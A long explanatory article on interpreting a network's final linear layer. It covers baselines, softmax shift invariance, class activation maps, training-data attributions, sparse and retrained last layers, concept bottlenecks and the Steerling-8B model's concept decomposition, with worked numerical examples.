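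Many methods average over a set of baselines to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary, and *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several. Because the last layer is linear, averaging the contributions over a thousand reference images gives the same result as comparing once with their mean embedding.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because what an attribution means depends on its baseline. In its tests on two sets of physical simulations, switching the baseline from zero to the mean hardly changed how faithful the attributions appeared. A faithfulness score may therefore not help the analyst choose a baseline, and the analyst has to decide which comparison the reader needs.

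### Different contributions, equal probabilities

Even with a fixed baseline, the contributions to one logit can be misleading, because adding the same amount to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose an input has the embedding φ = (2, 1), the network has two classes, A and B, with b = 0, and we add (5, −5) to the weights of both classes.

| | Weights | Contributions | Logit | Probability |
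|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | (1, 2) | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| B, original | (0, 3) | 0 and 3 | 3 | 0.27 |
| A, shifted | (6, −3) | 12 and −3 | 9 | 0.73 |
| B, shifted | (5, −2) | 10 and −2 | 8 | 0.27 |
| A minus B, both versions | (1, −1) | 2 and −1 | 1 | – |

The shift adds 5φ₁ − 5φ₂ to both logits, so the two networks give the same probabilities for every input. Yet in the original network the second feature appears to support A as much as the first does, while in the shifted network it appears to oppose A. The difference between the classes is the same in both networks, with the first feature favouring A by 2 and the second favouring B by 1.

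Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change a single logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. They therefore call single logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in this way. It gives the same probabilities as the original, but its heatmaps tend to look the same whatever class it assigns.

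This can also happen without deliberate tampering, because only weight decay removes any component the rows of W share at initialisation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposes subtracting the average row from every row. In the example, this gives A weights of (0.5, −0.5) and contributions of 1 and −0.5 in both versions.

### Contrasts between classes

Subtracting the average row compares a class with all the classes equally. For an ImageNet classifier that hesitates between two breeds of dog, most of the comparison would then be with vehicles, furniture and other classes that were never plausible. It is usually better to pick one rival class and explain the difference between the two logits:

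(w_A − w_B)·φ(x) + b_A − b_B

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this for concepts extracted from an image classifier. It also averages the results over a group of images, such as those the network confuses, to describe the boundary between two classes.

The choice of rival can reverse a feature's role. The toy network's third feature favours "bird" over "cat", but "cat" over "dog". The constants also matter, since they give "dog" an advantage of 0.5 over "cat" when no feature is active.

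If there is no obvious rival, an analyst can explain the probability instead. Its derivative with respect to a feature is

∂p_c/∂φⱼ = p_c (w_cⱼ − Σᵣ pᵣwᵣⱼ)

where w_cⱼ is the weight of feature j for class c, and the sum runs over all classes r. A small increase in a feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if its weight for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of classifier. The third feature's weight for "cat" is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.38, so increasing the feature makes "cat" more likely, although it also helps "bird". The formula amounts to a contrast with all the other classes in proportion to their probabilities, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the corresponding point about backpropagating from a softmax output instead of a logit.

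With only two classes, explaining the probability gives the same relative contributions as explaining the difference between the logits. In the example with A and B, the probability of A rises from 0.5 at a baseline of zero to 0.731. Integrated gradients divides this rise into 0.462 and −0.231, the same ratio as the contributions of 2 and −1 to the logit difference.

### Class activation maps

A list of feature contributions doesn't show where in an image the evidence came from. If the network ends in average pooling, it is possible to carry the sum back one step further. Let Fⱼ(p) be the value of feature map j at position p, and let P be the number of positions. Since φⱼ is the average of Fⱼ(p), we can exchange the order of the two sums:

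w·φ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ (1/P) Σₚ Fⱼ(p) = (1/P) Σₚ M(p), with M(p) = Σⱼ wⱼFⱼ(p)

M is the class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. Its average over all positions is exactly the logit without b.

Suppose the two coordinates of the embedding (2, 1) from the example with A and B are the averages of two feature maps, each with four positions. The table shows A's map before and after the shift in the weights, and the map for the difference between A and B.

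| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | A, original | A, shifted | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 6 | −9 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

In the original network, the bottom right corner looks like the strongest evidence for A. After the shift, it looks like the strongest evidence against A, though no probability has changed. The contrast is negative in this corner, which means the corner favours B. Many implementations set negative values to zero before displaying a map, which would hide the corner and raise the average of the contrast from 1 to 1.75.

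Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, describe the same distortions and propose a different remedy. They keep the features but train a new last layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and use its weights to compute the maps. To test a map, they multiply the image by it and measure how far the class score drops. For a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds, the average drop shrank from 44 to 14 per cent, which suggests that the new maps preserve more of the relevant regions. For a VGG-16 on photographs of cars, it grew from 31 to 44 per cent. The new maps show what the new layer responds to, so they can't replace a contrast as an explanation of the original network's choice.

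The derivation requires that the linear layer directly follow average pooling. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to replace the fully connected layers of older networks with pooling and retrain the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Grad-CAM, a later method, averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map and uses the result as the map's weight. In a network with average pooling, this gives the same heatmap up to a constant factor, but in other networks the heatmap generally no longer adds up to the logit.

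### Why a map location is not a pixel's responsibility

Zhou and colleagues used the maps to locate objects by drawing a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum. With five guesses per image, their best network had a localisation error of 43 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 51 per cent for a method based on pixel gradients. The maps therefore often fall on the object, but that doesn't show which pixels the network used.

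Each position in the last feature maps depends on a large region of the image, which can be most of the image in a deep network. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps of a 50-layer residual network have only 7 by 7 positions, and enlarging a map to the size of the image adds no detail within each square.

A more basic reason for caution is that averaging ignores order. We could shuffle the positions within the last feature maps without changing any logit. This would scramble the map, but the network would still be the same function of the pixels. The maps look sensible because convolutional layers tend to keep information near its place in the image, but the linear last layer doesn't guarantee that information stays there.

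### From features to pixels and tokens

To reach the pixels themselves, an analyst needs to know how they affect each feature. Write J for the Jacobian of φ at x, the table of derivatives with one row per feature and one column per input coordinate. By the chain rule, the gradient of a logit with respect to the input is

∇ₓ(w·φ(x)) = Jᵀw

The last layer gives w exactly, and J accounts for all the earlier layers. At the toy network's test input, the rows of J are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), because the second unit is inactive. The gradient of the cat logit is 1·(1, 1) + 0.5·(1, −1) = (1.5, 0.5). The gradient of the dog logit is (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0). A small change in the second input moves both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between "cat" and "dog".

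*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tracks each input token's contribution forward through a transformer instead of carrying a gradient back. Each token's initial vector is attributed entirely to that token. The method runs the network with its attention scores and neuron activations fixed at their normal values, so that each layer's output is a sum of parts, one per token. The dot product of each final part with a row of W is that token's share of the logit, and the shares add up exactly to the logit. When a Llama model completed "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" with "Germany", "capital" had a share of 5.27 and "Berlin" had 3.48.

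However, the terms in the exact sum depend on how each neuron's output is divided among the tokens, since a neuron responds to all their parts together. Hong and colleagues divide it by a softmax of how strongly each part activates the neuron, but another rule would also give an exact sum. Holding the attention scores fixed also means that a token gets no credit for directing attention to other tokens.

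The shares can still be useful. Hong and colleagues put false information into prompts and used the method to find the tokens that most activated a linear detector of untruthful text. Masking these tokens raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 10 to 43 per cent. An earlier masking method reached 26 per cent, and the model scored 58 per cent without the false information. The new method beat the earlier one in ten of twelve combinations of model and data set.

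### Which part of which training example?

Feature contributions and representer values divide the same logit in two directions. If w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), then

w·φ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢφⱼ(xᵢ)φⱼ(x)

so every pair of a training example and a feature has its own entry. For the earlier network with a horse image and a car image, the entries are:

| | First feature | Second feature | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|
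| Horse image | 6.6 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Car image | −3.3 | −2.2 | −5.5 |
| Feature contribution | 3.3 | −1.1 | 2.2 |

Each row adds up to a representer value, and each column adds up to a feature contribution. Most of the horse image's influence comes from the first feature. The second feature's contribution is small and negative because the horse image offsets half of the car image's negative effect.

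The pixel maps that Yeh and colleagues computed for each training example come from differentiating the representer sum:

Jᵀw = Σᵢ αᵢJᵀφ(xᵢ)

The map for example i, Jᵀφ(xᵢ), shows which pixels of the test image would make it more similar to that example.

The maps add up to the whole gradient only if the weights are in the span. In the toy network, the first training example has the map (1, 1) with coefficient 2, and the second has the same map with coefficient −1. Their weighted sum is (1, 1), but the gradient of the cat logit is (1.5, 0.5). The remaining (0.5, −0.5) comes from the third weight, which neither example accounts for.

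Yeh and colleagues' maps show parts of the test image, not the part of a training image that mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address the second question and illustrate it with ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. The rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂. Every training example but one has a second coordinate of zero, so only the last example, (0, c), provides any information about x₂. If X is the matrix of training inputs and A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, the prediction for a test input x is

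f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀAx = Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢxᵢₖ(Ax)ₖ

Each term of the double sum belongs to one coordinate k of one training example i. For the test input (0, t), the first coordinate of Ax is zero and the second is t/(c² + λ). The only nonzero term is the one for the second coordinate of the last example, so it equals the whole prediction, tc²/(c² + λ). With c = 2, t = 3 and λ = 1, the prediction is 2.4, which is below the true value of 3 because of the penalty.

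A deep network has no such formula, so Bacha and George score how a training image affects a test image by the cosine between the gradients of the two images' losses with respect to the parameters. They then differentiate this score with respect to the pixels of the training image. In one example, the training image contains a person and a dog, and the method highlights the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

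These maps show only how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not each pixel's share of the prediction. For the last-layer kernel, the corresponding map on training image i is αᵢ times the gradient of K(xᵢ, x) with respect to xᵢ, if αᵢ is held fixed. Yeh and colleagues' map uses the gradient with respect to the test image x instead.

### Weights that the training logits don't determine

If we remove the one informative example from the ridge regression, the second coordinate is zero in every remaining training input, so the penalty sets that coordinate's weight to zero. A network trained without a penalty could keep its initial weight for that coordinate, and that weight would still appear in feature attributions.

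The problem can arise even when every feature is active in training. Suppose the training embeddings are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the weights are w = (3, 1), and b is fixed at zero. The training logits, 4 and 8, depend only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of (2, 2) or (10, −6) would produce the same logits. The projection of w onto the span of the training embeddings is (2, 2), and the out-of-span component is (1, −1).

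| Test embedding | Part of the weights | First feature | Second feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | In the span | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Out of the span | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| | Whole | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | In the span | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | Out of the span | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Whole | 6 | 0 | 6 |

For the test embedding (1, 1), the out-of-span parts cancel, so dividing the prediction among the training examples would leave no remainder. The training data still don't fully explain the prediction, because the training logits don't determine that the first feature contributes three times as much as the second. That ratio comes from the initial weights or the optimiser's path.

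The contributions of 3 and 1 still describe the network correctly, since setting the first feature to zero lowers the logit by 3. But the resulting embedding, (0, 1), is unlike anything in the training data, where the two features always vary together.

### Interventions outside the observed span

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Sparse autoencoders rewrite each of a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers often choose the features that correlate best with a behaviour, then edit the activations to change that behaviour. The paper examines whether these correlations can predict the effect of an edit.

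Let F(h) be the output as a function of the activation vector h. Take all differences between observed activations, and let ζ be a vector perpendicular to every one of them. For any observed activation h₁, the function

F(h) + ζ·(h − h₁)

has the same value as F on all the observed activations, so no statistic computed from the activations and outputs can tell the two apart. But if an edit changes the activations by u on average, its average effect under the new function differs by u·ζ. When u lies outside the span of the observed differences, some choice of ζ makes the effect any number whatsoever, positive or negative.

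In the two-feature example, lowering the first feature by 1 changes the logit by −3. Adding t(1, −1) to the weights leaves both training logits unchanged and makes the effect −3 − t. The result rests on three main assumptions:

- The analyst considers every function that one can obtain from F by adding a linear function and a constant. If we knew instead that training had put the weights in the span, they would have to be (2, 2), and the effect would be −2.
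- The average edit lies outside the span of the observed differences. An edit along (1, 1) has a known effect in the example.
- The analyst has only activations and outputs. With access to the network, the gradient gives the effect of a small edit directly, and for the last layer this gradient is w.

There are also technical conditions on the smoothness of F and the size of the edits.

Guo and colleagues tested four language models on eleven tasks. A steering edit adds a multiple of one feature's direction, and the typical edit lay almost entirely outside the span of the differences observed within a group of similar prompts. This is partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, so a larger sample might cover more of the edit. When they removed single features and the output changed, gradients predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per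 cent of cases, against 17 to 35 per cent for a linear fit to the observations. The gap is large partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the linear fit often predicted zero for features inactive at the last token.

For very large steering edits, at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. A logit is linear in the last-layer embedding φ, so the gradient exactly predicts how an edit to φ changes the logit.

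### Reporting the two parts of a contribution

Guo and colleagues suggest reporting how much of an edit lies outside the observed span. The same may also be worth reporting for feature contributions, but this is an inference from the last layer's equations, and no experiment has shown that it helps readers.

For a contrast between classes A and B, let d = w_A − w_B, and split it into its projection Pd onto the span of the training embeddings and the remainder v. The contribution of feature j relative to a baseline φ′ then has two parts:

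dⱼ(φⱼ(x) − φ′ⱼ) = (Pd)ⱼ(φⱼ(x) − φ′ⱼ) + vⱼ(φⱼ(x) − φ′ⱼ)

A report would list both parts and their sum. The sum describes what the network computes, and the second part is the portion that the training logits do not determine. If the baseline is the mean training embedding, the second parts add up to the remainder left after dividing the prediction among training examples. Listing the second parts individually is also important, because large ones can cancel in the total, as they do for the embedding (1, 1).

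For a residual network whose training embeddings span the whole space, the second part is zero for every feature. For a large language model, this part depends on the cutoff below which a direction counts as unused, so the report should state the cutoff.

The split also depends on the scale of the features. If we triple the second feature in the example and divide its weight by three, the network computes the same function, but the in-span contributions for the first test embedding change from 2 and 2 to 0.4 and 3.6. Rescaling doesn't affect a yes-or-no test of whether the training logits determine a feature's weight. They determine the weight of feature j exactly when the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere lies in the span. In the earlier three-dimensional example, with training embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the training logits determine the first two weights but not the third.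 With training embeddings (1, 1) and (2, 2), they determine neither weight.

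## Can the last-layer features be made readable to people?

A reader learns little from a list of 2,048 contributions from unnamed features, even if the contributions add up exactly to a logit and the training data determine every weight. An engineer can shorten the list by refitting the last layer to use fewer features, or can train the features to match concepts that people can name.

### Using fewer features

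In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Madry keep a trained network's embedding φ and replace its last layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. They fit it with the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. For a single output and squared error, the elastic net minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ) − b)² + λ(ρ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − ρ) Σⱼ wⱼ²)

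Here yᵢ is the target, λ is the strength of the penalty, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the penalty is L1. A classifier uses the cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error.

The L1 part produces the zeros. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and feature j has covariance cⱼ with the target. The best weight is then

wⱼ = sign(cⱼ) max(|cⱼ| − λρ, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − ρ))

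With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, features with covariances of 0.65, 0.21 and 0.08 get weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Raising λ removes more features, so an engineer can trade accuracy for a shorter list.

Wong and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough for an accurate last layer. They also showed people a few of the features behind a class and asked them to predict how the classifier would respond to images. The features had no names, so they showed each one with its weight, a synthetic image that strongly activates it, and the relevant patches of real images. People did better with features from the sparse layer than from the original one.

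The short list describes the refitted last layer, not the original one. If several features carry nearly the same information, the L1 penalty may keep one and drop the rest, even though the original network used them all.

### Separating bad features from bad weights

Refitting the last layer can also correct its mistakes. Suppose most waterbirds in a set of training photographs appear on water and most land birds on land. A network may then rely on this spurious correlation between bird and background, and misclassify a duck in a field. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson keep φ fixed and retrain only the last layer, using a small data set without the spurious correlation. If accuracy on the rare combinations recovers, the features already contained the necessary information, and the original last-layer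 weights caused the errors.

Two small networks show the difference. Let s be 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a land bird's, and let g be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The first network has the features s and g, with weights 1 and 2. The second has a single feature, s + 2g, with weight 1. Both compute the logit s + 2g and predict "waterbird" when it is positive.

| Photograph | Logit in both networks | First network, retrained weights 1 and 0 |
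|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | 1 |
| Land bird on water | 1 | −1 |
| Land bird on land | −3 | −1 |

Retraining the last layer fixes both errors in the first network. In the second, no choice of weight and constant can fix both, because the land bird on water has a higher feature value than the waterbird on land. The fault is in φ, and only retraining the earlier layers can fix it.

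Real networks can fall between these two cases. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that the new weights don't depend on the background.

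The method also requires someone to know which photographs break the correlation. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) attempts to remove the need for such group labels. If the features had names, an engineer might notice a large weight on "water in the background" without having suspected the correlation beforehand.

### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) trains each feature to match a named concept. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for instance, could first estimate "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space", then compute the severity as a weighted sum of the two. One training loss compares the estimates with concept labels, and another compares the final prediction with the correct answer.

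The second loss can push extra information into a concept, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a language model's "sports" feature has an activation of 0.9 for text about men's football and 0.6 for text about women's football, and its weight for the token "he" is 2. The feature then adds 1.8 to the logit for "he" in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Both contributions are correct, but the difference of 0.6 is information about gender, which the name "sports" doesn't cover.

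Koh and colleagues' remedy is to train the concept estimates separately from the final prediction, which learns from the true concept labels. But a fixed list of concepts can't capture everything a language model needs to predict text, so later generative versions add unlabeled features, usually called unknown concepts.

### How Steerling-8B splits a logit

Steerling-8B is a language model with about 8 billion parameters and a very large concept bottleneck. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues developed it at the company Guide Labs and describe its design and tests in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The results below are therefore the developers' own unless another source is named. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of predicting only the next token, but its output layer is still linear.

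A concept module sits between the last hidden layer and the output matrix. It works in four steps:

1. One small network computes an activation aᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 known concepts. Each concept has a learned vector cᵢ, and the known part of the embedding is k = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ.
2. A second small network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, with activations a′ⱼ and vectors c′ⱼ. The unknown part is u = Σⱼ a′ⱼc′ⱼ.
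3. The residual is whatever the two parts miss, e = φ(x) − k − u.
4. The output matrix receives k + u + e.

The logit of a token with row w is therefore

w·k + w·u + w·e = Σᵢ aᵢ(w·cᵢ) + Σⱼ a′ⱼ(w·c′ⱼ) + w·e

Each term in the first two sums is one concept's contribution. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms plus a residual.

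### What the exact sum guarantees

The sum k + u + e equals φ(x) exactly, whether or not k and u are accurate, because the module defines the residual e as φ(x) − k − u. Madsen and colleagues note this identity when they compare versions with and without the residual. Changing a concept's activation therefore has no effect on the logit if the model then recomputes the residual.

Suppose φ(x) = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), so the logit is 3. The concept "sports" has the vector (1, 0) and activation 0.8, and an unknown concept has the vector (1, 1) and activation 0.9.

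| | "Sports" | Unknown concept | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| "Sports" set to 0, residual recomputed | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| "Sports" set to 0, residual held fixed | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Madsen and colleagues require a faithful explanation to predict the effects of interventions, and they argue that an additive bottleneck does so exactly. If the sum includes a residual, their claim also requires the residual to stay fixed. Otherwise, the contribution of 0.8 does not correctly predict the effect of removing "sports".

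An early LessWrong post about *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry, that training on concept labels might make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The post gives an argument but no test. Training partly counteracts this problem by randomly dropping the residual, with probability 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in a shorter second stage, so the model has to make some predictions from the concepts alone.

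### How much do the concepts carry?

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues compute

(|w·k| + |w·u|) / (|w·k| + |w·u| + |w·e|)

and average it over predictions on held-out text. The result was 0.876 after the second stage of training and 0.893 after instruction tuning, which leaves 12 and 11 per cent for the residual.

The measure combines known and unknown concepts, so a high value doesn't mean that most of the prediction comes from named concepts. As with the shares of training examples, large contributions that cancel also distort the percentage. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown part −9 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 95 per cent, even though the residual supplies half of the logit of 2.

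Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, which is good evidence that the known and unknown concepts together contain most of what those tasks require.

Training without a residual from the start made the concepts' share 1 by construction, but it worked less well. With a backbone of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported only small losses of accuracy from adding the module in an earlier design that also had no residual.

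People can name the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. Researchers can find such concepts by multiplying each concept's vector by the output matrix and seeing which tokens' logits it raises most.

### Do the names fit?

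The names of the known concepts come from an automatic pipeline. A language model tagged 44 million passages of text, producing 14 million different tags. The developers grouped similar tags into clusters, had the language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to label 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts.

To check the names, Madsen and colleagues listed the words unusually common in passages with each concept. Nine people saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses, a borderline one in 27 per cent, and only noise in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

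| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Automatic pipeline | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The automatic names were therefore at least as good as the names people wrote. But the study compares names with words in the labelled text, so Steerling-8B could still have learned something different from what a concept's name describes.

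In a separate test of the trained model, a language model rated how well the names of a random sample of concepts matched the tokens that each concept's vector raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic tokens and 4 means a good match with minor noise. The judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, had also written the names, so it may overlook the same problems it missed when writing them.

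This test shows what a concept does to the output, but not when it becomes active. Guide Labs' announcement reports an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts in held-out text, which means that a passage labelled with a concept almost always scores higher for that concept than a passage without the label. Neither test rules out leakage, because a "sports" feature could detect sports reliably, favour sports words and still carry information about gender.

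The developers limit leakage by replacing the predicted activations with the labels for part of training. In an experiment with a smaller model, the match between names and tokens was about 3.7 when they lowered the replacement rate to one half, but 2.6 when they lowered it to zero. In Steerling-8B they lowered the rate to zero only in the second stage, and the match didn't get worse.

They also penalise linear dependence between the known and unknown parts, so that the two don't represent the same information. The measured dependence fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage but rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. The penalty acts only on the unknown part, so it doesn't stop a known concept from containing extra information.

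### Steering as a test of the explanation

If a concept's vector represents the concept, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about the concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts, following the approach of *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They added the vector in several layers before the concept module. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The two scores were combined using the harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

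| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced worse text. Roughly a third of the concepts, from among the less frequent ones, never became active at any steering strength. These problems occurred even though the sum of concept contributions was already exact in this model. The sum describes only the last step, whereas an edit to earlier layers also passes through nonlinear layers that were not trained on such edits.

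The developers therefore trained the model to respond to steering. They added one loss that rewards the model for activating the concept after an injection, and another that rewards it for producing words unusually common in text about the concept. In a shorter run, this training raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 with little effect on benchmark scores. The final model scores 1.15, about the same as prompting, though the prompting result comes from the earlier model.

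Good steering scores also don't show that a concept can be changed independently of others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that current studies usually detect or steer one concept at a time. The Steerling-8B test has the same limitation, since it scores only the target concept and the general quality of the text. Steering "sports" could change how the model writes about gender without lowering either score.

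### Parameters and benchmark scores

The concept module accounts for about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its size grows in proportion to the number of coordinates in the embedding, while the rest of the network grows faster, so the developers expect the module's share to be below 1 per cent in the largest models. In a network with a backbone of about 10 million parameters, the same list of concepts takes up 89 per cent of all parameters.

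The table compares the model before instruction tuning with others of similar size. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

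The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, and all are much older than the best small models of late 2026. Because the models differ in data and computation, we can't tell from these scores how much the concept module lowers performance.

Madsen and colleagues trained models smaller than Steerling-8B on the same data, with and without the module. They conclude that the module causes a small loss that stays constant with scale. But training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, and they present no model of its size trained the same way without the module. Their conclusion is therefore an extrapolation at 8 billion parameters.

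### Similar training text

Steerling-8B also comes with a search tool that finds training passages similar to its output. A separate model computed an embedding for each of the 11 billion training passages. A small network maps Steerling-8B's averaged hidden states into the same embedding space, and the tool returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity.

Madsen and colleagues state that the results show similarity, not causation, and they don't claim that the retrieved passages influenced the output. Six months earlier, Guide Labs had announced such passages as the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues' description is the accurate one, because hidden-state similarity poorly predicts what would change if the model were retrained without a passage. The similarity also depends partly on the separate model that computed the passages' embeddings.

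### Outside use of the explanations

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses Steerling-8B's concept contributions to study a change in behaviour. Adding examples that encouraged action to the prompt made the model more overconfident when answering questions, such as one from a person with a headache and fatigue. The researchers compared the concept contributions in its answers with and without these examples. The largest changes were mainly in concepts for procedures and general reasoning, not in medical concepts.

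A list of unnamed features could not have suggested this. But the study uses the explanations without checking them. Its conclusion depends on accurate concept names, and the developers' ratings suggest that some names only partly fit the model's features.
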